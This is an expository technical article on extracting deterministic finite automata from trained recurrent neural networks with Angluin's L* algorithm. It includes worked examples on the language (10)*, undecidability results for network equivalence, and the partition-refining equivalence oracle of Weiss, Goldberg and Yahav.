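# Learning automata from trained recurrent networks with Angluin's L* algorithm

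## Recurrent networks as acceptors of words

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one symbol at a time and stores what it has read so far in a list of numbers. Training sets the network's weights so that its outputs fit a collection of examples, but it is hard to tell from the weights what rule the network follows on untested sequences. One way to find out is to learn from the network a finite automaton, a machine whose states and transitions a person can write down in full. The usual learner is L*, an algorithm published by Dana Angluin in 1987 that learns through queries to a teacher. Since 2018 researchers have used trained networks as the teacher, so that the automaton describes the network's behavior.

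Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, gives two reasons to extract such an automaton. It can help explain how networks represent languages internally, and it expresses the network's behaviour in a form that existing verification tools can handle. For example, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether two finite automata accept the same sequences.

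### Words, languages and finite automata

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols. A word is a finite sequence of symbols from the alphabet, including the empty word, which has no symbols. A language is any set of words. Over the alphabet {0, 1}, the pattern `(10)*` stands for the language whose words repeat 10 any number of times, including none: the empty word, 10, 1010, 101010 and so on.

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has five parts: an alphabet, a finite set of states, one initial state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for every state and symbol. The machine starts in the initial state and makes one transition for each symbol of the word. If it ends in an accepting state it accepts the word, and otherwise it rejects it. A language is regular if some DFA accepts all of its words and no others. Three states are enough for `(10)*`:

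| State | Accepting? | Next state on 1 | Next state on 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | yes | Just read 1 | Dead |
| Just read 1 | no | Dead | Start |
| Dead | no | Dead | Dead |

Given the word 1010, the machine goes from Start to Just read 1 and back twice, then accepts. Given 100, it returns to Start after two symbols, then moves to the dead state, which it can never leave. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), Wang, Zhang and colleagues call this a "garbage state" and point out that a network needs rejected words among its training examples to learn it.

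Three states are also the fewest possible. Just read 1 and Dead both reject, but they cannot be merged. The words 1 and 11 lead to these two states, and when a 0 is appended to each, the automaton accepts 10 and rejects 110. The 0 is a separating suffix, a word that, when appended to two words, makes one accepted and the other rejected. Two words with a separating suffix must lead to different states in any correct automaton. A DFA is minimal if no DFA for the same language has fewer states, and each regular language has only one minimal DFA, apart from the names of the states.

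Some languages are not regular. To check that parentheses balance, a machine must track how many are still open, and since that number has no upper limit, no finite set of states is enough.

### The network as a machine with very many states

A recurrent acceptor is a recurrent network with a classifier attached. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022), in *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)*, describe it by an initial hidden state h(0) and two functions. The update g computes each new hidden state from the last one and the next symbol,

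h(t+1) = g(h(t), x(t+1)),

and the classifier f turns a hidden state into a verdict, accept or reject. The hidden state h is a vector of real numbers, and x is a vector that encodes the symbol. With a two-letter alphabet, 0 might become (1, 0) and 1 might become (0, 1). To classify the word 10, the network computes h(1) from h(0) and the code for 1, computes h(2) from h(1) and the code for 0, and returns f(h(2)).

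The simplest update, the Elman network, multiplies the old hidden state and the input by matrices of trained weights, adds a constant vector and applies the hyperbolic tangent: g(h, x) = tanh(W₁x + W₂h + b). Elman networks are hard to train on long words, so the usual architectures today are the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), which add trained gates that control how much of the past the network keeps at each step. An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step, which Weiss and colleagues join into one hidden state. Older work on extraction mostly used second-order networks, whose update multiplies each hidden value by each input value. Methods that treat g and f as black boxes apply to all of these architectures without change.

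A recurrent acceptor and a DFA are the same sort of object. Marzouk treats both as instances of a "sequential machine", which has a state set, an initial state, a transition function and an output function. Both are deterministic, so the same word always leads to the same state and verdict. They differ in their state sets. A DFA for `(10)*` is back in Start after 10, 1010 and 101010, while a network may hold a different vector each time. These vectors may lie close together, but closeness alone does not guarantee the same verdicts on every continuation. The network's state set is infinite in theory, and although it is finite on a real computer, it is still far too large to enumerate, since fifty 32-bit numbers allow 2¹⁶⁰⁰ combinations.

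The larger state set also makes the network more powerful than a DFA. Weiss and colleagues note that some recurrent architectures can count, so a network may have learned a non-regular language, which a DFA can only approximate.

### Language models as acceptors

Many recurrent networks do not classify words as accepted or rejected. After each prefix of a word, a language model computes a probability for every possible next symbol, including an end symbol that marks the word as complete. It trains only on positive examples, which are words in the language, because its task is to predict how such words continue.

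Weiss and colleagues turn such a model into an acceptor with a threshold t between 0 and 1. The acceptor accepts a word w₁w₂…wₙ if two conditions hold:

- for each position, the model gives the symbol that actually comes next a probability of at least t, given the symbols before it;
- after the whole word, the model gives the end symbol a probability of at least t.

Suppose a model of `(10)*` assigns a probability of 0.55 to the symbol 1, 0.44 to the end symbol, and 0.01 to the symbol 0 at the start of a word. With t = 0.1, the acceptor accepts the empty word and rejects every word that begins with 0. To make the rejection permanent, the construction adds an artificial dead state, represented by a vector that no input can produce. A vector of 2s works for LSTMs and GRUs because some entries of their hidden states always lie between −1 and 1.

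The threshold applies to the probability at each step, not to the probability of the whole word, so a long word can be accepted even though its total probability is tiny. For example, a word of 100 symbols, each with probability one half, has a total probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The stepwise rule accepts this word with any threshold below one half, while a threshold on the total would have to be no higher than 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

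Changing the threshold t changes the acceptor's language, so an automaton learned from the acceptor describes the model together with its threshold. If twenty symbols are legitimate at some point, at most ten of them can have a probability of 0.1 or more, so a threshold of 0.1 excludes at least half of them. Weiss and colleagues used 0.1 for words made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, and 0.01 for nested brackets of three kinds.

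### The network's language and the intended language

The intended language is the set of words that the network was supposed to learn to accept, and the network's language is the set of words that the trained network does accept. Training pushes the network's language towards the intended one, and a test on held-out words compares the two on a finite sample. A perfect score shows that they agree on the test words, but they may still differ on others. The test covers only a tiny fraction of all words, since there are 2¹⁰⁰ binary words of length 100 alone.

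An automaton learned from a network can be judged by its agreement with the network, which is the share of test words that both classify alike, or by its accuracy on the task, which is the share that it classifies as the intended language requires. Marzouk makes a similar distinction, measuring how well the automaton approximates the network separately from how often the procedure recovers the target automaton. Agreement is the relevant measure for finding out what a network does, because a faithful automaton reproduces any faults in the network, and these lower its accuracy on the task.

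Keeping the two apart in an experiment requires an intended language that is known exactly. The customary choice is a set of seven small regular languages that Tomita proposed in 1982. In the version of Weiss and colleagues they are as follows, with the number of states of the minimal DFA, counting the dead state where there is one:

| No. | Words in the language | States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `1*` (only 1s) | 2 |
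| 2 | `(10)*` | 3 |
| 3 | no odd run of 1s with an odd run of 0s anywhere after it | 5 |
| 4 | no 000 | 4 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
| 6 | number of 0s minus number of 1s divisible by 3 | 3 |
| 7 | `0*1*0*1*` | 5 |

The definitions vary slightly between papers, as *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) remarks, and this can change which words belong to a language. Wang and colleagues define the third language as requiring a run of 0s of even length after any run of 1s of odd length. On the natural reading of that rule, 100110 belongs to the language, but the definition in the table excludes it because the single 1 at the front has a single 0 somewhere after it.

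The seven languages also differ in how rare their words are. Of the 1,024 binary words of length ten, the second language contains one and the fifth contains 512. The size of a language's automaton is a poor guide to how hard the language is to learn. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU with 50 hidden values on each language, and only the sixth, whose automaton has three states, gave trouble. The first network trained on it had 78 percent validation accuracy after 100 passes through the data, but a second attempt with different training settings succeeded. The Tomita languages remain in use, as in *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (2024), but they are small, and success on them is weak evidence of success with larger alphabets or automata.

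### Extraction from a fixed partition

Researchers were extracting automata from recurrent networks long before anyone used queries to do it. They started from the observation that when a network has learned a regular language well, its hidden states tend to form clusters that resemble the states of a DFA. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, divided the range of each hidden value into q equal intervals, which splits the space of hidden states into boxes. Their procedure starts in the box that contains h(0), feeds the network each symbol in turn, and records which box the new hidden state falls into. Each newly reached box becomes a new state of the automaton, accepting or rejecting depending on the network's output. If the search returns to a visited box, it records the transition and stops following that path. When the search finds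 no new boxes, a standard algorithm minimizes the automaton.

With N hidden values there are qᴺ boxes. This was manageable for the networks with eight hidden values in the 1996 experiments, because the search visits only some of the boxes. With fifty hidden values, even q = 2 gives about 10¹⁵ boxes, so later work replaced the boxes with clusters. Wang and colleagues collect the hidden states that a network passes through on its test words and sort them into K clusters with the k-means algorithm, which assigns each state to the nearest of K centres. They then count the transitions between clusters. If the same symbol leads from one cluster to several others, they keep only the most frequent transition.

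Either way, someone has to choose q or K before the extraction starts. A partition that is too fine wastes computation but does no lasting harm, because minimisation merges equivalent states. One that is too coarse can produce the wrong automaton. Suppose that a network has learned `(10)*` perfectly, but one region contains the hidden states for both Just read 1 and Dead. Omlin and Giles represent each region by the first vector to reach it. If that vector comes from the word 0, the region becomes a dead state and the automaton accepts only the empty word. If it comes from the word 1, a 0 leads from the region back to Start, so the automaton accepts 00. The network makes neither mistake, and the procedure has no step that would detect the error.

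A more basic objection, which Wang and colleagues attribute to Kolen (1994), is that a recurrent network can drive nearby hidden states exponentially far apart, so any division into regions may produce transitions that look random even though the network is deterministic. In their own experiments with second-order networks on the Tomita languages, extraction was very insensitive to the initial hidden state. This is reassuring for small, well-trained networks, but it gives no way to choose K.

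In practice, researchers ran the extraction for several values of q and chose one of the resulting automata. Omlin and Giles recommended the smallest q whose automaton classified the whole training set correctly, and by their own standard this rule worked well. They trained 25 networks on 1,000 words from a language with a random ten-state DFA. On random words of length 1,000, the networks misclassified 4.59 percent on average, while the automata chosen by this rule misclassified 0.02 percent.

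So the automata were far better at the task than the networks they came from, which made them less accurate as descriptions of those networks. If one classifier is wrong on 4.59 percent of the words and another on 0.02 percent, the two must disagree on at least 4.57 percent. Omlin and Giles wanted the grammar behind the training data, so an automaton that omits the network's errors was an improvement for their purpose, though the omission is a defect for someone who wants to find those errors.

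Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, took the network itself as the standard. They objected that the earlier methods fix the partition in advance and cannot detect when it is too coarse. They proposed using the trained network as the teacher for L*. They believed this was the first attempt to apply exact learning (learning a language from queries without approximation) to a given recurrent network. When the learner asks whether a word belongs to the language, the network answers by reading the word. The learner's other question, whether a proposed automaton is correct on every word, is much harder for a network to answer.

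## The L* algorithm and what it demands of a teacher

In *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, Angluin (1987) describes a teacher who knows a language and a learner who knows only its alphabet. The learner has to find a DFA for the language by asking two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the language contains a given word. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a DFA, the hypothesis, and asks whether it accepts exactly the teacher's language. If it does not, the teacher must return a counterexample, a word that the hypothesis and the teacher classify differently. Angluin calls a teacher who can answer both kinds of question "minimally adequate".

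### Prefixes that share a state

The learner must work out which words lead to the same state of the target automaton, knowing only whether individual words are accepted or rejected. The Myhill-Nerode theorem makes this possible. It groups words into classes, with two words in the same class exactly when no suffix separates them. In Marzouk's statement, a language is regular if and only if the number of classes is finite, and each state of the minimal DFA then corresponds to one class, made up of the words that lead to it.

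Words with a separating suffix must lead to different states, so every DFA for the language needs at least one state per class. One state per class is also enough. If no suffix separates u and v, none separates u0 and v0 either, because if z separated u0 and v0, then 0z would separate u and v. Each symbol therefore leads from any given class to exactly one class, as the transitions of a DFA must.

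The language `(10)*` has three classes: the words in the language, those words followed by a single 1, and all remaining words. These match the states Start, Just read 1 and Dead. Balanced parentheses have infinitely many classes, since each number of unclosed parentheses needs its own class. Fisman notes in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* that algorithms for learning automata typically rely on this match between states and classes.

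### The observation table

L* fills in a small part of an infinite table that has a row for every word and a column for every suffix. Each cell records whether the row's word followed by the column's suffix is accepted. Two words are in the same class exactly when their rows in the full table are identical.

*Self-Verifying Predicates in Büchi Arithmetic* (Khodier, Schaeffer and Shallit, 2025) defines the observation table by a finite set S of prefixes and a finite set E of suffixes. Both sets initially contain only the empty word. The table has a row for every word in S and for every word in S extended by one symbol, and a column for every suffix in E. The learner fills the cells by asking membership queries. S always contains every prefix of its members, and E always contains every suffix of its members.

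If two rows differ, a suffix in E separates the two prefixes, and they certainly belong to different states. If two rows are the same, the learner treats the prefixes as one state for the time being, although a suffix that is not yet in E may separate them. Before it can build an automaton, the table must have two properties:

- It is closed if the row of every extended word matches the row of some word in S. If the row of sa matches none, the automaton would lack a state for the symbol a to lead to, so the learner adds sa to S.
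- It is consistent if, whenever two words in S have the same row, their extensions by any one symbol also have the same row. If s and t have the same row but sa and ta differ in the column of some suffix e, the longer suffix ae separates s and t, and the learner adds ae to E.

In a closed and consistent table, the distinct rows of S become the states of the hypothesis. The row of the empty word is the initial state. A state is accepting if its row has an accepting entry for the empty suffix, and the symbol a leads from the row of s to the row of sa. The hypothesis agrees with every answer in the table. Reading s leads to the row of s because S contains all prefixes of s, and reading e from there gives the recorded answer for se because E contains all suffixes of e.

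The learner then asks an equivalence query. If the teacher returns a counterexample, the learner adds it and all its prefixes to S, fills in the new rows, repairs the table where necessary and builds the next hypothesis. Later variants of L* use the counterexample more efficiently.

### A complete run on (10)*

The teacher accepts the empty word and rejects 0 and 1. S contains only the empty word, so the rows for 0 and 1 match no row in S and the table is not closed. The learner goes through the rows in alphabetical order, so it adds 0 to S and asks about 00 and 01. The teacher rejects both.

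| Prefix | In S? | Empty suffix |
|---|---|---|
| empty word | yes | accept |
| 0 | yes | reject |
| 1 | no | reject |
| 00 | no | reject |
| 01 | no | reject |

This table is closed and consistent. The words 0 and 1 have identical rows because the only suffix tested so far is the empty one. Both symbols therefore lead from the initial state to the same rejecting state, and no symbol leads out of it. The first hypothesis accepts only the empty word.

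The teacher answers the equivalence query with the counterexample 10. The learner adds 1 and 10 to S and asks about 11, 100 and 101, all of which the teacher rejects. Now 0 and 1 are both in S with the same row, but the teacher rejects 00 and accepts 10, so the table is inconsistent. The learner adds the suffix 0, which separates the two prefixes, to E and fills in the new column.

| Prefix | In S? | Empty suffix | Suffix 0 | State |
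|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty word | yes | accept | reject | Start |
| 0 | yes | reject | reject | Dead |
| 1 | yes | reject | accept | Just read 1 |
| 10 | yes | accept | reject | Start |
| 00 | no | reject | reject | Dead |
| 01 | no | reject | reject | Dead |
| 11 | no | reject | reject | Dead |
| 100 | no | reject | reject | Dead |
| 101 | no | reject | accept | Just read 1 |

The table is closed and consistent again, and its three distinct rows give the correct automaton. For example, the row of 10 matches that of the empty word, so a 0 leads from "Just read 1" back to "Start". The teacher approves this hypothesis. The whole run took two equivalence queries and verdicts on 14 different words.

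A partition too coarse for `(10)*` can produce two faulty automata, and the first hypothesis is one of them. If the learner had added 1 before 0, it would have proposed the other, which accepts 00. In L*, the equivalence query exposes either mistake, and the learner then finds the suffix that corrects it.

### The guarantee and its two assumptions

As Khodier and colleagues state Angluin's theorem, L* learns any regular language in time polynomial in n, the number of states in the language's minimal DFA, and m, the length of the longest counterexample. Ali, Sun and Zhao (2019), in *Model Learning*, add that L* returns the minimal DFA if the teacher answers every query correctly.

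The procedure ends because each counterexample leads to at least one new distinct row. Without one, the states and transitions would stay the same, and so would the hypothesis. But the old hypothesis misclassifies the counterexample, while the new one must agree with the table, which now contains the correct classification. Distinct rows belong to different classes and there are only n classes, so the learner needs at most n equivalence queries. The length m matters because the learner adds every prefix of a counterexample to S, so an unnecessarily long counterexample enlarges the table.

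The theorem assumes that the target language is regular and that the teacher answers both kinds of query correctly. If the language is not regular, there are always more classes to find, so no hypothesis can be right. A wrong answer to a membership query puts a false entry in the table, which may separate two prefixes that belong together. If the teacher wrongly approves a hypothesis, the learner stops too early. In the run above, a teacher that approved the first hypothesis would have left the learner with an automaton that accepts only the empty word.

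Some problems do allow an exact teacher. Khodier and colleagues take an infinite sequence that a finite automaton can generate, and look for a DFA that reads three numbers i, j and n and accepts exactly when the blocks of length n at positions i and j are equal. Apart from conditions on how the numbers are written, a hypothesis is correct exactly when it passes two checks, which together amount to a proof by induction. It must accept whenever n is 0, and it must accept (i, j, n+1) exactly when it accepts (i, j, n) and the next symbols of the two blocks match. A program can run these checks in polynomial time, and a failed check leads to a counterexample. The amount of computation depends on the size of the final automaton, so this method can take much less work than the usual direct construction. For the Tribonacci word, the direct construction passes through an automaton with 323,831,403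 states on the way to a result with 26.

### Why membership queries are not enough

A lock is an automaton over {0, 1} that accepts a single secret word of length n and rejects everything else. It has n + 2 states, one for each prefix of the secret word, including the empty prefix, plus a dead state. Even if the learner knows that the language is a lock of length n, it needs 2ⁿ − 1 queries in the worst case if it can ask only membership queries. It already knows that words of any other length are rejected, and each query about a word of length n rules out only that word, unless the word is the secret. For n = 40, the automaton has 42 states, and the learner may need about a trillion queries.

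Equivalence queries make the same lock easy to learn. For any n above 1, the first hypothesis of L* rejects every word, so the only possible counterexample is the secret word. Its prefixes reach all the states on the path to acceptance, and L* then finishes with only polynomially many more queries.

An equivalence query saves the learner this search because the teacher has already done it. If the teacher can test hypotheses only by classifying words one at a time, the search is necessary again. Suppose a hypothesis misclassifies only one unknown word of length 40. With no other information about the teacher, a procedure may again have to try about a trillion words to find the mistake.

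### The network as teacher

A recurrent acceptor answers a membership query in one forward pass, which takes computation proportional to the length of the word. Ali and colleagues point out that a learner must be able to reset the system between queries because the queries have to be independent. This can be a real constraint for hardware, but a network only has to be returned to its initial hidden state.

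The answers are also correct by definition, because the target is the network's language. If a network trained on `(10)*` accepts 0110, then 0110 belongs to the language that L* is learning, and the automaton should accept it too.

A network with fixed precision has finitely many hidden states, so its language is regular. However, the number of hidden states is also the only general upper bound on the size of the DFA, and fifty 32-bit values allow 2¹⁶⁰⁰ of them. A running time polynomial in n, the number of states in the minimal DFA, is therefore useful only if the network's language needs far fewer states than this bound.

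The equivalence query remains the difficulty. Weiss and colleagues called answering it exactly "likely to be intractable" and used an approximation. They did not prove this, but closely related problems have been proved intractable.

### What is proved about exact equivalence

The proofs build on a 1995 result by Siegelmann and Sontag, which *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) summarises. Networks with a single recurrent layer, rational weights and a saturated linear activation, which replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1, can simulate any Turing machine, and 886 hidden units are enough. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) outlines the construction. One hidden unit stores a binary string as the digits of a fraction in base 4,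 so it works as a stack, and a machine with two stacks can simulate any Turing machine. Since the string can grow without limit, the hidden unit needs unlimited precision.

The 1995 network does its computing after reading the whole input, whereas networks in ordinary use stop computing at the last symbol. Chen and colleagues therefore studied language models that simulate one step of the machine per symbol. These models have one recurrent layer, rational weights of unlimited precision and the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with 0. Two such networks are equivalent if they assign the same probability to every word.

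Chen and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide whether two recurrent networks are equivalent. Given any Turing machine, they build a network that simulates it over the one-letter alphabet {a}. After each symbol, the network gives the end symbol a probability of one half while the machine runs. When the machine halts, this probability jumps to e/(e+1), about 0.73. If the machine never halts, a word of n letters has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, the same as in a trivial network that always gives a and the end symbol equal probability. An algorithm that could tell whether these two networks are equivalent could also tell whether any given Turing machine halts, which is impossible.

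Marzouk and de la Higuera showed that the comparison remains undecidable even when a single-state probabilistic automaton replaces the trivial network.

Both theorems are about comparing probabilities, while L* requires comparing accept/reject decisions. Marzouk and de la Higuera list a version of that problem as open, namely whether an algorithm can decide if a DFA accepts exactly the words whose total probability reaches a given cut-off. Another construction by Chen and colleagues seems to settle it for unrestricted ReLU networks. They build a network from any Turing machine so that every word has a probability below 0.12 if the machine runs forever, and some word has a probability of at least 0.25 if it halts. With a cut-off of 0.2, the DFA that rejects every word is correct exactly when the machine never halts, so no algorithm can decide whether that DFA is correct.

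Undecidability depends on unlimited precision. A network on a real computer has finitely many hidden states, so a program could in principle run it alongside the DFA through every reachable pair of states and look for a disagreement. The obstacle is then the time this takes, on which Marzouk and de la Higuera have two results:

- For ReLU networks of unlimited precision, comparing the probabilities of all words up to length m with those of a probabilistic automaton is EXP-hard, so in the worst case it takes exponential time. Their proof uses a one-letter alphabet, which has only m + 1 words up to that length. The time is exponential in the number of digits of m, so the result says little about comparisons on short words.
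- Deciding whether the two probabilities of some word up to a given length differ by more than a given amount is NP-hard, which rules out an efficient algorithm unless P = NP. This holds for networks of finite precision, and they argue that it extends to LSTMs and GRUs. But the network in the proof has only two hidden units and gives all words of the same length the same probability. The difficulty lies in the automaton, which encodes a logical formula in transitions that branch at random, and a DFA has no such transitions.

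The network can encode the formula instead. It reads n symbols as the truth values of n variables, stores them in n hidden units, and uses a multilayer classifier to accept exactly the words of length n that satisfy the formula. This requires only modest precision. The DFA that rejects every word is equivalent to this network exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. An efficient method for exact equivalence queries would therefore solve the satisfiability problem efficiently, which is also impossible unless P = NP.

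These are all worst-case results about networks with hand-chosen weights. They rule out an efficient method that works for every network, but they do not show that a network trained on a small regular language is hard to compare with a DFA.

### Why no state is spurious

Since the teacher cannot answer equivalence queries exactly in general, it has to use an equivalence oracle, a procedure that searches for counterexamples and approves the hypothesis if it finds none. The oracle may approve a wrong hypothesis, so L* no longer guarantees the correct automaton. The hypothesis still never has more states than the minimal DFA for the network's language.

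To see why, take any two states of the hypothesis. They come from two prefixes s and t with different rows, so E contains a suffix e for which the network accepted one of the words se and te and rejected the other. The prefixes s and t therefore belong to different Myhill-Nerode classes of the network's language. Since this holds for every pair of states, a hypothesis with k states shows that the language has at least k classes, and by the Myhill-Nerode theorem any DFA for it needs at least k states. If the language is not regular, it has infinitely many classes and the bound holds trivially.

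This argument does not depend on the equivalence oracle. The oracle influences which words enter the table, but the network classifies every one of them. A poor oracle can therefore stop the learning before all the states have appeared, but it cannot add a false one. Weiss and colleagues similarly say that each separate state is justified by concrete input to the network. They contrast this with methods that partition the network's hidden states, where a bad partition can leave unnecessary states in the automaton even after minimisation.

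An automaton can satisfy the bound and still be wrong. Both states of the first hypothesis for `(10)*` were genuine, yet it rejected 10, 1010 and every longer word in the language. The automaton can also have more states than the intended language needs, because the network's errors can require extra states. Weiss and colleagues trained GRU networks with 50 hidden values on random languages over three letters, each with a ten-state minimal DFA, and stopped each extraction after 30 seconds. Two of the three extracted automata had 11 states and the third had 155. The third network's language therefore needs at least 155 states, although the network had classified at least 99.9 percent of its validation words correctly.

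## Equivalence queries by refining a partition of the hidden states

To answer an equivalence query, an oracle needs something finite to compare the hypothesis with. The oracle of Weiss and colleagues divides the space of hidden states into regions and explores them as Omlin and Giles did. This produces an automaton with one state per region, called the abstraction. Older extraction methods returned this automaton as their end result, but here the oracle uses it only as a second approximation of the network, to look for mistakes in the hypothesis.

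If the hypothesis and the abstraction disagree on a word, one of them misclassifies it, and running the network on the word shows which one. If the hypothesis is wrong, the word is a counterexample for the learner. If the abstraction is wrong, the partition is too coarse, so the oracle splits a region and resumes the comparison. Nobody has to choose the number of regions in advance. The partition carries over from one equivalence query to the next, so it only becomes finer.

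### Exploring the two automata side by side

The comparison relies on the fact that L* always proposes a minimal DFA. Let f(q) be the verdict of region q in the abstraction and δ(q, a) the region that follows q on the symbol a, and let f′ and δ′ be the same functions for the hypothesis. The two automata accept the same language exactly when some mapping m assigns a hypothesis state to every reachable region so that

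- m sends the initial region to the initial state of the hypothesis;
- f(q) = f′(m(q)) for every region q;
- m(δ(q, a)) = δ′(m(q), a) for every region q and symbol a.

Several regions may share a hypothesis state, because the abstraction need not be minimal. A single region cannot have two hypothesis states.

The oracle builds this mapping while it explores the network, so it can stop at the first disagreement without computing the whole abstraction. Write v(w) for the hidden state of the network after it has read the word w. The oracle keeps a queue of hidden states, together with the words that led to them, and starts with the empty word. It then repeats three steps:

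1. Take the next hidden state v(w) from the queue and compare the network's verdict on w with the verdict of the hypothesis.
2. If an earlier word has already served to explore the region of v(w), go back to step 1. Otherwise w becomes the representative of that region.
3. For each symbol a, compute v(wa), find its region, and find the state that wa reaches in the hypothesis. If the region has no hypothesis state yet, assign it this one. If it already has a different one, there is a conflict. Otherwise add v(wa) to the queue.

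The queue is first in, first out, so the oracle visits short words before long ones. If the queue empties without a conflict, the oracle accepts the hypothesis. For a given partition, the search always ends because the oracle extends only one word per region.

### Classification conflicts and partitioning conflicts

In a classification conflict, the network and the hypothesis classify the word found in step 1 differently, so the oracle immediately returns it as a counterexample.

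In a partitioning conflict, step 3 finds two words u and w that lead to the same region but to different states of the hypothesis. Since the hypothesis is minimal, these two states have a separating suffix s. The oracle finds it by following the same symbols from both states until one state accepts and the other rejects. The hypothesis therefore gives us and ws different verdicts. The abstraction gives them the same verdict, because it treats u and w as one state. The oracle then runs the network on both words:

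- If the network and the hypothesis differ on us or ws, that word is a counterexample.
- If they agree on both, the network accepts one of the words and rejects the other. The suffix s then separates u from w in the network's own language, so their hidden states should not share a region, and the oracle splits it.

Suppose a network has learned `(10)*` and the partition wrongly puts v(0) and v(1) in one region. A method with a fixed partition cannot detect this error, but the oracle can if L* has already proposed the correct automaton, with the states Start, Just read 1 and Dead. In that automaton, the word 0 leads to Dead and the word 1 to Just read 1, and the suffix 0 separates these states. The network also rejects 00 and accepts 10, so the partition must be at fault.

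Several words may have reached the region before the conflict arose. The oracle tries the suffix on each of them and splits the region only if none yields a counterexample. If it finds several counterexamples, it returns the shortest, because in the experiments long ones often made the hypothesis larger without making it more accurate.

This preference for correcting the hypothesis makes sense because the procedure finally returns the hypothesis. Weiss and colleagues also tested returning the abstraction instead when time runs out. On imperfectly trained networks, the last hypotheses agreed with the network on 76 to 90 percent of the words on average, and the last abstractions on only 61 to 70 percent. They suspect that L* does better because its hypotheses must be right for every combination of prefix and suffix in the observation table. The abstraction depends only on the verdict of each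 representative and the regions that its one-symbol extensions reach.

### Splitting a region

A split must separate the hidden state that caused the conflict from those that reached the region before it, without undoing any earlier separation. The oracle therefore represents the partition as a decision tree whose leaves are the regions. To find a hidden state's region, it starts at the root and follows the branch given by the classifier at each node until it reaches a leaf. A split replaces one leaf with a node and two new leaves, so it adds exactly one region and does not change the others.

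The classifier at each node is a support vector machine, which places the boundary between two groups of points so that the gap on either side is as wide as possible. A Gaussian kernel allows the boundary to curve. The wide gap leaves room for nearby hidden states to fall on the same side as the new one, in the hope that they behave the same way. Weiss and colleagues regard this kernel as a natural choice but did not compare it with others.

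The support vector machine sometimes fails to separate the new hidden state from all the earlier ones. The oracle accepts the split if it separates the new state from at least one of them, and leaves the others to be separated later if further conflicts require it. After each split, the oracle restarts the exploration, or continues from the same point if the result would be the same.

Each split is justified by two words that the network classifies differently when the same suffix is added to both. This keeps the partition small, but also means that it becomes finer only when the hypothesis distinguishes two words that share a region. An early hypothesis distinguishes very few words, so it and the automaton built from the partition can be crude in the same way and agree.

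### How the oracle can accept a wrong automaton

For example, suppose the network has learned `(10)*` perfectly and L* has just proposed its first hypothesis, which has two states, Start and Reject, and accepts only the empty word. The partition has a single region that covers the whole space.

The network and the hypothesis classify the empty word the same way. The oracle extends it by 0 and finds v(0) in the partition's only region. That region is already assigned to Start, but the word 0 leads to Reject, which creates a partitioning conflict. The empty suffix separates Start from Reject. Like the hypothesis, the network accepts the empty word and rejects 0, so the oracle splits the region to separate v(0) from v(empty).

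There are now two regions, region 1 with v(empty) and region 2 with v(0). The hidden state v(1) played no part in the split and may lie on either side. Suppose that it falls into region 2, along with v(00) and v(01). The oracle starts again, takes 0 before 1, and visits five words:

| Word | Region | Hypothesis state | Network's verdict | Does the oracle extend it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty word | 1 | Start | accept | yes |
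| 0 | 2 | Reject | reject | yes |
| 1 | 2 | Reject | reject | no |
| 00 | 2 | Reject | reject | no |
| 01 | 2 | Reject | reject | no |

Every verdict matches and each region has only one hypothesis state, so the oracle accepts the wrong automaton. The oracle never visits the word 10. The word 0 reached region 2 before the word 1 did and became the region's representative, so the oracle did not extend 1.

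If the oracle takes 1 before 0, the first conflict splits v(1) from v(empty). If v(0) and v(1) again end up in the same region, 1 is now its representative, so the oracle goes on to 10, which the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects. If v(10) lies in region 2, it enters the queue and causes a classification conflict. If it lies in region 1 with v(empty), it causes a partitioning conflict, because the hypothesis sends the empty word to Start and 10 to Reject. The separating suffix is empty, so the oracle runs the network on 10 itself. In both cases the oracle returns 10 as a counterexample, and L* finds the correct automaton.

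In this case, the order of exploration determines whether the learner gets past its first hypothesis. Weiss and colleagues treat the order as unimportant and mention fixing it only as a way to make the procedure well defined.

If the first hypothesis has only one state, a wrong answer is even harder to avoid. One state cannot cause a partitioning conflict, so the oracle never splits the single region. It then visits only the empty word and the one-symbol words, all of which L* has already queried. For a language such as email addresses, which contains no words that short, the oracle would always accept an automaton that rejects everything.

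### Two safeguards

Weiss and colleagues therefore add two safeguards, a coarse first split and a check on sample words.

The first time the oracle refines the partition, it uses the coarse split instead of the support vector machine. It compares the hidden state that caused the conflict with the mean of the earlier ones, picks the d coordinates in which they differ most, and splits the whole space at the midpoint of the gap in each one. The experiments used d = 10, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 regions. This resembles the intervals of Omlin and Giles, but the number of regions depends on d, not on the number of hidden values.

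In the constructed case, the cuts go through the ten coordinates in which v(0) and v(empty) differ most. They separate v(1) from v(0) if at least one cut passes between the two. The oracle therefore has ten chances to detect that 0 and 1 differ, but it may still miss the difference because v(1) did not affect where the cuts were placed.

The initial coarse split seems to produce most of the regions. In the runs on imperfectly trained networks, the final partitions had between 1,029 and 1,035 regions on average, so support vector machines made only about five to eleven splits after the first 1,024 regions.

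The oracle checks sample words in one of two ways. If an accepted and a rejected word are available, it tests both at every equivalence query. This prevents it from accepting a one-state automaton, which must misclassify one of them. Otherwise, the oracle draws random words whenever it is about to accept, and returns any that the network and the hypothesis classify differently. For the small regular languages, Weiss and colleagues drew 100 words each time, with lengths chosen uniformly from 0 to 10.

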